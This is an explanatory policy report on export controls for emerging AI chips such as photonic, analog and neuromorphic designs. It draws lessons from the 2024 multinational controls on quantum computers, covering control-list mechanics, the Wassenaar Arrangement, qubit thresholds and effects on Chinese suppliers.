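# Export controls on new kinds of AI chips and the lessons of quantum computing

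## Export control lists and the alternatives to GPUs

An export control is a law that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a government licence. Most of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, as lasers, machine tools and computers do. Governments describe them in control lists, and an exporter whose product matches an entry may need a licence to ship it. Since October 2022, the best-known entries have covered the chips that train and run artificial intelligence. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks.

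Other kinds of chip can do the same arithmetic as GPUs by different physical means. Photonic chips do part of it with light. Analog chips use continuous quantities such as electric currents, and neuromorphic chips are modeled on neurons and often pass short pulses called spikes. The policy question is whether governments should add these chips to export control lists before they compete with GPUs, as several governments did with quantum computers in 2024, when those machines had little practical use.

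### How a control list works

Most of the argument about AI chips concerns the US list, the Commerce Control List, which is maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce. Each entry has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read it. In 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics, one of ten categories (computers are category 4). The A marks equipment and components, as opposed to production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) or technology (E). The remaining digits indicate the reason for the control and whether other countries share it. For instance, 000 to 099 stand for national security, while BIS keeps 900 to 979 for controls that a group of countries has adopted outside the formal international regimes.

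A control list entry seldom covers a whole class of product. It usually contains a threshold, a measured value at or above which an item is controlled, so that only fast computers, for example, need a licence. Choosing the measure is hard because the drafter has to predict which property of a machine will continue to matter. Adjusted peak performance, an older US measure defined for digital computers in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, is a rate of additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long. Under another definition there, a system is a supercomputer if it can perform 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet, presumably so that machines scattered across a country do not count as one supercomputer.

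Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination as well as the entry that the item matches. The Country Chart has a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control, and an X in a cell means that a licence is required. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item bound for Chad under an invented entry, 2A000, which is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad's row has an X in the relevant national security column but none under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exporter may still be able to use an exception. The one for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for this entry, but another, for a broad group of destinations, might apply. Some real entries specify destinations themselves instead of using the chart, and a few require a licence for every country.

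The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials treat applications. The requirement for selling controlled chips to China was in practice a ban. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, observed that applications generally faced a presumption of denial.

The letter E in an ECCN marks a control on technology, meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. BIS defines this broadly enough to include blueprints, formulae, conversations and whatever a visitor can learn by looking at a machine. For a mature product, a technology control complements the control on the product itself, since a country that cannot buy the item may try to build it. When a product is immature, there may be hardly anything to ship, while the know-how is in laboratories and in the heads of researchers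 who move between countries. A product control would then restrict very little, and a technology control could restrict a good deal of ordinary research.

Governments also have tools that do not depend on listing the item. Allen and Goldston distinguish list-based controls from end-user controls, which restrict sales to named companies or people, and end-use controls, which restrict otherwise uncontrolled items when the buyer intends to use them for a specific purpose, such as weapons of mass destruction. The United States can also restrict what its citizens do for foreign chipmakers, and it applies some of its rules to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. A US firm could not ship even an unlisted photonic chip to a company under a blanket end-user restriction.

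### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the ways around it

One country's export control achieves little if buyers can get a comparable item from a source the control does not reach. Export control officials call this foreign availability, and it is the main reason governments coordinate their controls. During the Cold War, seventeen countries, most of them NATO members, coordinated through a committee known as COCOM, which disbanded in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a forum for controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Thirty-three states founded it three decades ago, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat.

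Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list, which each member then applies through its own laws. The WTO describes the decisions as politically binding, and members carry them out at their own discretion. Unlike COCOM, which had an adversary, the Arrangement officially targets no state or group of states, and Russia is a member.

Every change to the lists requires consensus. Allen and Goldston note that the chance to add an item typically comes once a year, and that an addition can take up to three years even when conditions are favourable, which they have not been. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) notes that consensus gives each member a veto, and cites reports that Russia had used it to block important controls on emerging technologies. Its source for the blocking was testimony to the US Senate by Kevin Wolf, a former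 head of US export administration, so the public evidence is second-hand. The process has not stopped entirely, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records another round of updates to the lists.

States that cannot get a control adopted at Wassenaar have turned to plurilateral controls, in which several like-minded governments each adopt a matching entry under national law. Allen and Goldston mention an informal version of this called "Wassenaar minus one". In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for chipmaking equipment that no regime had listed, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment, both as part of a reported deal with the United States. Neither country needed new legislation. The Dutch government used a public-security clause in EU law, and the Japanese government used a 1949 statute.

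The European Union as a bloc came to this later, because its common list had followed the decisions of the international regimes. The 2025 update was the first to include items from outside them, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The regimes could not agree unanimously on these items, but EU members endorsed them, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains. On the legal basis, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes the list as following both regime decisions and commitments that EU states made, as Wassenaar members, to control additional items uniformly. The latest update, which the EU published in November 2026, adds some advanced computing chips. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech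 goods with military potential* (2026) reports that these include chips with one or more digital processing units.

One weakness of plurilateral controls is delay. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, which Allen and Goldston interpret as stockpiling. The comparison covers too few months to rule out ordinary growth, but most of the imports came from Japan and the Netherlands, which is consistent with stockpiling.

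Companies can also avoid list-based controls by moving production abroad. When Japan tightened licensing for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms legally moved production to their Korean subsidiaries. A list entry restricts only what leaves a territory, and most US allies have no equivalent of the American rules that still apply to a technology once it is abroad.

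### One calculation on four chips

To draft a control-list entry for a new kind of chip, officials have to describe what it does. For AI, the relevant task is narrow. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of weights, which are numbers learned in training. It computes each output by multiplying inputs by weights in pairs and adding up the results, a step engineers call multiply-accumulate. According to *Analog Computers, Part 2* (Maddison, 2026), such matrix arithmetic takes up 90 to 99 per cent of deep learning's computing time and energy.

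Suppose a layer has the three inputs 3, 0 and 2. The weights for its first output are 2, 5 and 1, and those for its second output are 1, 4 and 3. The layer has to work out:

2 × 3 + 5 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 8

1 × 3 + 4 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 9

A **GPU** stores these numbers in binary and divides the work among many small arithmetic units. With one unit for each output, the first step multiplies the input 3 by its two weights, giving running totals of 6 and 3. The second step adds 5 × 0 and 4 × 0, which changes nothing but ordinarily takes as long as any other step. The third adds 2 and 6, bringing the totals to 8 and 9. An actual GPU has thousands of units and processes whole blocks of a matrix together. But the weights must first move from memory to the units, and Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, present this bottleneck as a main reason for seeking other designs. The US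 score for AI chips, total processing performance, counts digital operations of this kind and scales them by their length in bits.

In one common type of **photonic chip**, three beams of light represent the inputs by their brightness, here 3, 0 and 2 units. Each beam splits into two equal branches, one per output, and each branch passes through an element that transmits a set fraction of the light. A passive element can't transmit more light than it receives, so the weights must be scaled down to at most 1. Dividing them by 5 gives fractions of 0.4, 1 and 0.2 for the first output and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6 for the second. The branches for each output end at a detector, which produces a current proportional to the total light it receives. Ignoring the halving of each beam, which affects both outputs equally, the detectors register 1.6 and 1.8. Multiplying by 5 to undo the scaling gives 8 and 9.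 The multiplication thus happens as light passes through the elements, and the addition happens at the detectors. Electronics usually prepares the inputs and reads the results.

An **analog in-memory chip** does the sum with electricity inside the memory that holds the weights, so the weights never have to leave it. It uses a crossbar, a grid in which each horizontal wire carries an input, each vertical wire collects an output, and a memory cell joins the wires at every crossing. The weight is the cell's conductance, or how easily it lets current through. Suppose the inputs are 0.3, 0 and 0.2 volts, and the cells on the first vertical wire have conductances of 20, 50 and 10 microsiemens. Current is voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), so the cells carry 6, 0 and 2 microamperes. Currents that meet on a wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), so 8 microamperes flow out at the bottom. The second wire,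 with conductances of 10, 40 and 30 microsiemens, delivers 9 microamperes. But Maddison points out that noise and small differences between components keep the result from repeating exactly, so the chip might return 7.9 on one run and 8.1 on the next. It also needs converters wherever it exchanges numbers with a digital circuit.

A spiking **neuromorphic chip** can express each input as a number of pulses, called spikes. Within a short window, the first input sends three spikes, the second none and the third two. Each spike makes the receiving neurons add the corresponding weight to a running total. The first neuron adds 2 three times and 1 twice, reaching 8, and the second adds 1 three times and 3 twice, reaching 9. The silent input causes no work, which is the source of the hoped-for energy saving. In a working network, a neuron normally fires a spike of its own when its total reaches some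 level, say 4, and subtracts that amount, instead of outputting its total. Here both neurons would fire twice, and the only remaining sign of the difference between 8 and 9 would be a remainder of 1 in the second.

The names of these chips overlap, because "photonic" refers to the medium, "analog" to the way a chip represents numbers, and "neuromorphic" to the way it organises its signals. Maddison notes that neuromorphic chips can be analog, digital or mixed, and Jung and colleagues describe lasers that behave as spiking neurons. One device could fit several legal definitions, or none of them.

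Operations are also hard to count consistently across these chips. The GPU performed six multiply-accumulate steps. The spiking chip performed ten additions and no multiplications, and in the crossbar the currents simply settled, with no separate steps to count. A threshold in operations per second therefore needs a rule for converting one kind of work into another. Similarly, a phrase such as "digital processing units" leaves unclear whether an analog array's operations count when the circuits around it are digital.

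### The timing problem

If one of these chips may come to matter for security, a government has to decide when to list it. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time its effects are plain, the technology has spread and control has become slow and expensive. For exports, a technology has spread once foreign firms make the item, or the target country has bought or learned to build enough of it.

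The first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easier to control early, applies less well to international controls. A single government can add an obscure chip to its list with little resistance because few firms sell it, but persuading other governments is harder when there is no harm yet to point to. Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, found that attempts to get new technologies onto the international lists had largely failed where the military use was unclear. One of his cases is a control that did pass. In 2013 Wassenaar members accepted a British and French proposal to control "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. When the United States moved to apply it, industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew its version and went back to renegotiate. The 2017 text was narrower and had many more exemptions.

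In Jones's other case, 3D printing, broad proposals failed in the regimes for missile and nuclear technology, but Wassenaar did adopt an entry for one type of printer that makes turbine blades. The entry was mainly meant to stop buyers from using the printer in place of production equipment already on the list. That argument is easier to make than one that depends on predicting a technology's military future. It could in principle apply to a photonic or analog chip, but only once someone can show that the chip does a controlled GPU's job.

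In the United States, section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to keep looking for emerging technologies that may need controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also place an item in a temporary class, the 0Y521 series, while it decides on a permanent entry. These measures make it easier to act early, but regulators still do not know which technologies will matter.

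A government can therefore make two kinds of mistake. It can act too early, controlling a machine that never becomes important or controlling an important one using a measure that doesn't capture what makes it important. Exporters and researchers then bear the cost of licences, and the entry may stay on the list long after the reason for it has gone. A government can also control an important technology too late, after the target country has stockpiled it or found another supplier. Both mistakes can happen with the same technology if an early entry with a poor threshold persuades officials that they have already dealt with it.

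## The quantum computer controls of 2024 and their effects

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are two-level physical systems such as single ions or small superconducting circuits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a weighted combination of the two, and several qubits can share a joint state that can't be captured by describing each one separately. For a few kinds of problem, this allows a quantum computer to use far fewer steps than any known program for an ordinary computer. Governments worry most that quantum computers will break the encryption that protects internet traffic. Existing machines are a long way from doing that, because slight disturbances destroy a qubit's state and operations on qubits often introduce errors. Alavi and Guryanova (2025), in *Regulatory measures on goods and services in the quantum computing industry*, found that no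 commercially available machine could yet correct its own errors. By then at least eleven governments had put quantum computers on their control lists.

### One text in eleven countries

Spain introduced export controls on quantum computers first, in May 2023. France followed in February 2024, the United Kingdom in April, Denmark and Canada in June, Germany and Italy in July, and Finland in August. The United States issued its rule on 6 September, and Norway and the Netherlands adopted theirs in October. Nguyen (2025) compared the texts in *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?* and found the technical specifications virtually identical.

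The wording of the controls came out of confidential talks among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, points out that the Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022. Its members still used it to draft shared wording on quantum computers, then legislated at home, so exporters did not have to deal with eleven different definitions of a quantum computer.

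The American version is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It gives quantum computers the code 4A906 and requires a licence for every destination. Officials presume approval for a group of close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia, and they judge the rest case by case. However, an exporter doesn't need a licence if BIS has recognised the destination as having equivalent controls. Alavi and Guryanova interpret this exception as pressure on other states to copy American policy. It does give them an incentive to do so, but eight of the other ten countries had adopted the text before the exception existed, so any American pressure on those eight must have come earlier, during the talks.

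The EU adopted the controls a year later in the European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), which was published on 14 November 2025 and took effect the next day. It lists quantum computers under the code 4A506, in what Hogan Lovells describes as a "500" series for items from outside the international regimes. The United Kingdom, which had its own entries from 2024, then began replacing them to match the EU's, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. AEB's summary of the November 2026 additions, *Check your material master*, includes nothing on quantum computers.

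### How the threshold works

The control depends on how many qubits a computer has and how often it fails at the controlled-NOT (C-NOT), an operation that flips one qubit if another is 1. Under the US rule, a computer needs an export licence if its average C-NOT error is at or below the threshold for its number of qubits.

| Physical qubits | Licence needed if the C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
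| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error |

The larger machines can be much more error-prone than the smaller ones. Suppose every qubit takes part in one C-NOT at the same time. A 34-qubit machine at its error limit performs 17 operations and makes an average of 0.0017 errors, or about one in every 590 such rounds. A 1,100-qubit machine at its limit performs 550 operations and makes an average of 3.3 errors per round. Without error correction, the larger machine would spoil almost any calculation at the first step.

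In quantum error correction, a group of physical qubits can jointly store one logical qubit, and checks on the group reveal errors so that the machine can reverse them. This works only if errors are rare enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that machines with more qubits can correct errors at higher error rates, up to a limit that levels off at about 1 per cent at around 2,000 qubits. It therefore treated the qubit count as a sign of engineering progress and the error rate as a sign of quality, and considered the two together more informative than either alone.

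Under a stepped threshold, though, a single qubit can determine whether a machine needs a licence. A machine with 99 qubits and an error of 0.05 per cent doesn't need one, but the same machine with 100 qubits does. At the top step, a machine with 1,999 qubits and an error of 0.7 per cent can be exported without a licence, while one with 2,000 qubits needs a licence at any error rate, provided that the qubits work to the system's own specification.

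The entry counts only physical qubits, not logical ones, and the operator must be able to set up, manipulate and read them. The machine must also be able to perform a two-qubit operation between any pair, though the two qubits need not be directly linked. The entry excludes annealers, which are quantum computers that settle into a low-energy state representing a good answer to an optimisation problem.

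Besides complete computers, the controls cover qubit chips and control electronics made for a listed machine, ordinary silicon circuits designed to work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, certain amplifiers, equipment for testing chips at very low temperatures, and purified forms of silicon and germanium. Cooling systems need a licence if they can remove at least 600 milliwatts of heat at or below 0.1 degrees above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. BIS based that limit on the products then for sale, reasoning that small refrigerators are mostly used for basic research and large ones are used to develop bigger computers, though it conceded that this distinction "is not clear-cut".

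Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than the one on computers. Suppliers of purified silicon already ship it with certificates of its isotope content, which an official can check against the limit. The limit on computers depends on C-NOT error, which is an average over many pairs of qubits and varies with the machine's calibration.

### Where the number 34 came from

The first countries to publish their lists did not explain the figures. The magazine New Scientist asked dozens of governments for the scientific basis and was told that it was secret for national security reasons, according to Slashdot's *Multiple Nations Enact Mysterious Export Controls On Quantum Computers* (2024). The UK government refused the magazine's freedom of information request on the same ground.

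In New Scientist's article *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*, Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computer company IonQ, guessed without inside information that the numbers in the controls might be related to the point at which an ordinary computer can no longer simulate a quantum one.

The arithmetic gives the guess some support. The most direct simulation stores one number, called an amplitude, for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Thirty-four qubits have 2^34 such strings, or about 17.2 billion. An amplitude has two parts, and at the usual precision each takes 8 bytes, which makes 16 bytes for the whole:

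2^34 × 16 bytes = 274,877,906,944 bytes, or about 275 gigabytes

That is more memory than a desktop computer has, but one large server can hold it. Each additional qubit doubles the requirement, so 40 qubits need 17.6 terabytes and 48 need 4.5 petabytes, which is within reach of the largest supercomputers. Thirty-four qubits is therefore at most the limit for a well-equipped laboratory server, and a government that wanted to control only machines beyond all classical simulation would have chosen a number in the high forties. Simulation also does not explain the rest of the table, since the memory needed does not depend on the error rate. Monroe objected to the reasoning he had guessed was behind the controls. He argued that a machine can be impossible to simulate and still be useless, and that restricting research in that grey area would stifle innovation.

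The United States gave its explanation in September. BIS had determined that a "near-term generation" of machines would have 34 or more qubits at the specified error rates, and that machines this sophisticated warranted control. This judgment about engineering progress is compatible with Monroe's guess, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 34 qubits rather than 30 or 40. Nguyen notes that BIS cited no studies, named no experts it had consulted, and didn't explain the individual steps of the table.

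Because governments haven't explained why they set the threshold at 34 qubits, it will be harder to correct later. If the figure was based on the memory of ordinary computers, officials should raise it as memory gets cheaper. If it was based on the needs of error correction, they should change it when correction methods improve, and may have to lower it. Outsiders who don't know the reason can't tell officials when it no longer applies, and companies commenting on the rule can only complain about its effects. Governments may have good reasons for not explaining the figure, since a full explanation could reveal which military uses they expect and how soon. But the officials who negotiated it will eventually move to other jobs, and their successors may keep it because changing a number they can't explain seems riskier.

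The matching text that made the controls effective also contributes to metric lock-in, in which a measure stays in law after the technology has moved away from what it measures. The US exception applies to countries whose controls have equivalent technical parameters, so a government that loosened its own threshold could lose licence-free access to American equipment. In practice, the participants would have to renegotiate the threshold together.

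### Which machines the threshold catches

IBM's Condor processor, announced in December 2023 with 1,121 qubits, would need a licence under the 2024 controls if its C-NOT error were 0.6 per cent or lower. Nguyen points out that Condor was the largest processor known to her when governments set a limit at 2,000 qubits. Her comparison overstates how far the controls were from existing machines, because 2,000 is only the highest qubit threshold in the table.

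The gap between the rule and the machines has more to do with error rates. In December 2024 Google announced Willow, a chip with 105 qubits, a size at which the 0.1 per cent error limit applies. Google gave average two-qubit errors of 0.33 per cent for the Willow chip it used for error correction and 0.14 per cent for another, so neither would need a licence under the computer entry. The threshold therefore misses the chip on which Google showed that adding physical qubits to a logical qubit made it more reliable, even though BIS meant the table to track error correction.

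Helios, which Quantinuum launched in November 2025, is an even closer case. It has 98 qubits and an average two-qubit error of about 0.08 per cent, among the lowest of any commercial machine. For machines with fewer than 100 qubits, the error threshold for a licence is 0.01 per cent, and Helios's error is about eight times that. With two more qubits of the same quality, it would need a licence. Quantinuum reported making 48 error-corrected logical qubits from the 98, which is a better guide to what the machine can do than its place in the table.

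Because error correction has improved, the number of physical qubits alone is no longer a good guide to how large a calculation a machine can complete. Eight months before Helios, Alavi and Guryanova estimated that one logical qubit would require between 100 and 10,000 physical ones. At those rates, a machine with 2,000 physical qubits would have at most 20 logical qubits, and possibly none. At Quantinuum's rate of about two to one, it would have nearly a thousand. The logical qubits would not be equally well protected in each case, though, since a code that uses fewer physical qubits usually corrects fewer errors.

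Better algorithms also change what a qubit count means, even when the hardware stays the same. Nguyen quotes an estimate that breaking strong encryption in eight hours would take 20 million qubits. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google, who had helped produce that estimate, published a method that would take less than a week with fewer than a million qubits.

Annealers are the clearest example of exempt machines already in use. D-Wave has sold time on them for years, and its 2025 model has more than 4,000 qubits. Annealers can't run the known code-breaking algorithms, so exempting them is reasonable if the controls are meant to protect encryption, but less so if they are meant to limit military optimisation, such as planning routes or schedules.

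Tianyan-504, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced in the same month as Willow, has 504 qubits and would need a C-NOT error of 0.4 per cent or lower to meet the threshold. But Western export controls can't stop China from using a machine built there. The operator offers foreigners access over the internet, and the service has had over 37 million visits from more than 60 countries, according to PostQuantum, a commentator's website. Listing hardware has little effect on such services. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would extend controls to remote access, and IBM was already blocking Chinese internet addresses from its quantum cloud in 2024.

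### Sanctions, product controls and Chinese suppliers

Much of the evidence on the effects in China concerns a different policy, the US Entity List, an end-user control that restricts exports of most American goods to the organisations it names. Officials usually refuse licences for these exports. BIS added the first Chinese quantum organisations to the list in 2021, including the company QuantumCTek. In May 2024 it added 37 Chinese entities, 22 of them for quantum work, including the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, the country's leading centre for the field.

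The product controls of September 2024 changed little for laboratories on the Entity List that wanted to buy from the United States, because they already needed a licence for any American refrigerator, whatever its cooling power. The controls mattered more for Chinese buyers not on the Entity List and for goods from Europe, where the leading makers of these refrigerators are Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain. The national control lists of America's allies may therefore have affected Chinese laboratories more than the American control list did.

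According to an August 2026 analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), summarised in The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy*, the UK government refused Oxford Instruments a licence to sell equipment to the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences. The refusal blocked that sale, but the academy reportedly bought refrigerators from the Finnish company Bluefors instead, before Finland's controls were fully in place.

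The argument that controls helped Chinese suppliers comes mainly from one researcher, Elias Huber, whose *Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (2024) draws on conversations with people in Hefei. Many researchers there had trouble getting foreign components but often regarded this as a short-term hindrance, and some locals thought the restrictions were good for the city. One domestic producer had moved into amplifiers and was offering research groups discounted samples. With no foreign alternative, the groups were willing to try an untested product and report back on it. Huber does not say how many people he spoke to, and researchers at sanctioned institutes have reason to play down the damage. He also published in August 2024, before the US product list existed, so what he heard can't be an effect of that list.

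*Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain*, his later commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, applies the argument to the product controls as well. In his account, the main obstacle for Chinese component makers had been persuading laboratories to choose an unproven local product over an established foreign one. The controls removed that choice and gave laboratories a reason to help local suppliers improve. Local suppliers could also repair equipment on site, while a foreign product might have to go back to Europe or the United States. Quantum hardware has a shorter and less specialised supply chain than advanced chips, which makes replacing foreign components more feasible. One researcher in China told Huber that a few good PhDs could produce a competitive substitute for most components within a few years.

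Some independent evidence supports this. The IISS analysts found that, within two years of the first controls, QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui province had begun factory production of their own dilution refrigerators, which superconducting quantum computers need. But QuantumCTek was already claiming an internationally competitive refrigerator in the summer of 2024, so its development must have started earlier. Huber himself says that strong state support, and American hints of controls from 2018 onwards, had laid the basis for domestic supply years before, so it is hard to know how much the 2024 lists added.

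Synthetic diamond, which is useful for quantum sensors and memories, offers a rough comparison because the new quantum lists largely left it under older rules with more gaps. The IISS analysts report that Chinese suppliers expanded production anyway. If substitution was also under way where the new controls were weak, those controls can't be the only cause of it.

The evidence that controls slowed Chinese laboratories is similarly thin. Huber accepts that the controls disrupted hardware work and talent development, and the IISS analysts think controls slow access to items made by only a few firms in allied countries. For goods with many suppliers, such as lasers, the analysts expect higher costs and delays more than outright denial. Chinese achievements after the restrictions don't refute the claim that controls slowed research. A Chinese team announced a record calculation with trapped ions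 three weeks after the May 2024 sanctions, and Tianyan-504 appeared three months after the US product list, but both groups must have bought most of their equipment well before. None of these works compares prices, delivery times or research output before and after a control.

Huber's argument and the case for delay are compatible because they concern different periods. A laboratory may lose a year or two waiting for a refrigerator, while a new supplier learns to make one that it will sell for decades. Whether the delay is worth creating that supplier depends on when the technology will matter. Huber expects some of the most important uses of quantum technology to be more than ten years away. If so, much of the delay came at a time when it had little military value, and the new suppliers will be there when the machines become useful. This is the strongest argument the quantum case offers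 against early control. It would be weaker if the technology progressed faster, or if the control covered an item that China could not replace in ten years.

### Western companies and research

Evidence on the controls' burdens in the West consists mostly of forecasts. For *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers*, Zhang (2024) interviewed three people in the weeks after the US rule. Carl Williams, a consultant and former government scientist, thought the outcome could have been worse but expected the reporting requirements to be hard on start-ups, which would have to hire lawyers for work that large companies do routinely. Kate Timmerman, who ran a Chicago quantum research partnership, said that officials had deliberately avoided inhibiting research in the United States or with foreign partners. Both spoke too early to have seen the rule's effects. BIS predicted about 800 more submissions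 from companies, but that figure includes the chipmaking and 3D-printing controls in the same document.

BIS's treatment of foreign staff is more revealing. Under US law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export to that person's home country. More than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and Williams said the largest group of foreign workers came from China. BIS concluded that requiring licences for people from China and similar countries would be "devastating" to progress in the field. Instead, it gave a general permission, on condition that employers report each year which of these employees had access to controlled technology and tell BIS within 30 days when one left. Kevin Wolf, the former export official, told Zhang that BIS was keeping the status quo while it gathered information, almost certainly to decide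 later whether to change it.

Nguyen argues that the quantum controls mainly regulate knowledge, because the machines at the top of the table have not been built but people are working on them. The text partly supports her, since it covers software and know-how for qubit chips and control electronics. But the most direct way to restrict knowledge would have been to restrict the people who have it, and the US government decided that this would harm its own laboratories more than China's. American research could withstand the quantum controls partly because BIS left out restrictions on people, which were the most likely to damage it.

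### Controls before there is a market

The IISS analysts see the quantum controls as part of a larger policy change they call "anticipatory containment". Governments have usually controlled a mature product first, and then the machines and materials needed to make it. With quantum computing, they restricted nearly every layer of the technology at once, from purified silicon to software, before any of it had a mass market.

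Controlling the inputs is sensible because nobody knows which kind of qubit will win, and regulators writing an entry for complete computers have to guess at a measure that suits all of them. A refrigerator is useful to anyone developing superconducting qubits, whichever design succeeds. But inputs go out of date along with the approach they serve. If ions or neutral atoms prevail, the limit on large refrigerators will matter much less, although some of those machines need cooling as well.

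Researchers disagree about whether quantum hardware has choke points, meaning items that only a few firms can supply. The IISS analysts name dilution refrigerators, purified silicon and control electronics. The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* summarises an article by Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su of the University of Macau, who argue that the young industry has no established supply chains or choke points and is therefore hard to control in the traditional way. The refrigerators suggest that both views are partly right. Very few companies could make them on an industrial scale in 2024, which gave licensing officials influence, but Chinese factories were soon producing their own. Purified silicon was a weaker choke point from the start because Russia and China already had some of the world's production capacity.

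The IISS analysts also warn that a choke point is valuable only while the company that occupies it stays in business. Controls take customers away from firms that have few to begin with. Governments have been offsetting this loss with public money. In May 2026, for instance, the US government signed letters of intent to invest $2 billion in nine quantum companies. An early control may commit a state to supporting its own suppliers until a market appears, and estimates of the cost of licensing paperwork do not include this support.

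### What could carry over to AI chips

Pairing a count with a measure of quality would suit analog and photonic chips well. Such chips can perform a huge number of operations per second at low precision, so a threshold on speed alone would cover devices too inaccurate to be useful for AI. The US score, total processing performance, depends on bit length, which an analog current doesn't have. The current does have a level of noise, which changes with temperature and calibration, as C-NOT error does, so a workable entry would have to specify how to measure it. A limit on precision could still fail in the same way as the limit on errors did for Helios, a 98-qubit machine, because engineers can train neural networks to tolerate noise, much as error correction lets a quantum computer tolerate faulty operations.

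Drafting the text together also seems worth copying, but with a common starting date. The Beijing academy could turn from a British supplier to a Finnish one because two governments with similar intentions acted at different times. Participants could also agree in advance when to review the threshold and record their reasons for it, in a confidential annex if necessary, so that later officials can tell when those reasons no longer apply. This would be easier before any company depends on the threshold. Sam Howell argued in 2023 for preparing quantum controls before imposing them, and the argument applies at least as well to chips that still have few buyers.

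Quantum computers also differed from new AI chips in that there was no established product to compare them with, so officials had to guess which physical properties would eventually make them dangerous. A new AI chip does a job that GPUs already do, so an evaluator can run the same neural network on both and compare speed, accuracy and energy use. Officials can therefore wait for evidence of performance, which the quantum negotiators could not do. But waiting is riskier with AI chips, because a photonic or analog chip that matched a controlled GPU would be valuable to a military or an AI company immediately, whereas a quantum computer that had just crossed the 34-qubit threshold had almost no practical use.

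The supply chains for quantum computers and new AI chips also differ. There are few large quantum computers, and many depend on refrigerators and specialists that a seller can withhold after delivery. Chips are small enough to smuggle and don't need this support. Factories can also make photonic and analog chips with much of the equipment they already have for other chips, and China has its own capacity to make both. A control on inputs would therefore either cover the few that are specific to these chips or restrict many that ordinary industry also uses. A badly drafted entry for quantum computers would have harmed hardly any commercial users, but a broad entry for photonic chips could cover the optical parts that telephone companies and data centres buy in bulk.

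## Neural and optical computers on the older control lists

Neural and optical computers have been on export control lists since the early 1990s, when hardly anyone sold them. They share an entry, 4A004, with systolic array computers. The entry has no performance threshold, so a computer that fits one of its three definitions can need a licence however slow it is. The neighbouring entry, 4A003, covers ordinary digital computers only if they exceed a certain performance score.

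Entry 4A004 is still in force. In August 2026 it was in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the US government's continuously updated edition. The EU and the UK list the same three items under the same number. The US entry restricts exports for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, with an exception for some shipments worth up to $5,000.

### Origins in the last COCOM lists

The code suggests that the entry came from COCOM, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor. American officials described the EU numbering in the Federal Register (1995), the US government's gazette. A 0 right after the letter marked an item from COCOM's lists, and a 1 marked an item from the missile regime.

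In May 1994, six weeks after COCOM disbanded, *Export Administration Regulations* (1994), a rule from BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, brought the American list into line with COCOM's final changes. Its software and technology entries mentioned 4A04, as the code was then written, alongside the other computer entries, so the control dates from May 1994 at the latest. In the UK, *The Export of Goods (Control) Order 1992* already had the present layout, with computers as category 4.

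The controls on neural and optical computers most likely originated in COCOM's overhaul of 1991. A White House statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1991) described a new "Core List" that halved the existing controls. COCOM had already cut its controls by a third in June 1990, so the two cuts together would have left only about a third of them. If neural and optical computers were on the Core List, governments chose to control them while releasing most other goods. Intel had announced an analog neural network chip in 1989, but neural and optical computers had no market comparable to that for ordinary computers.

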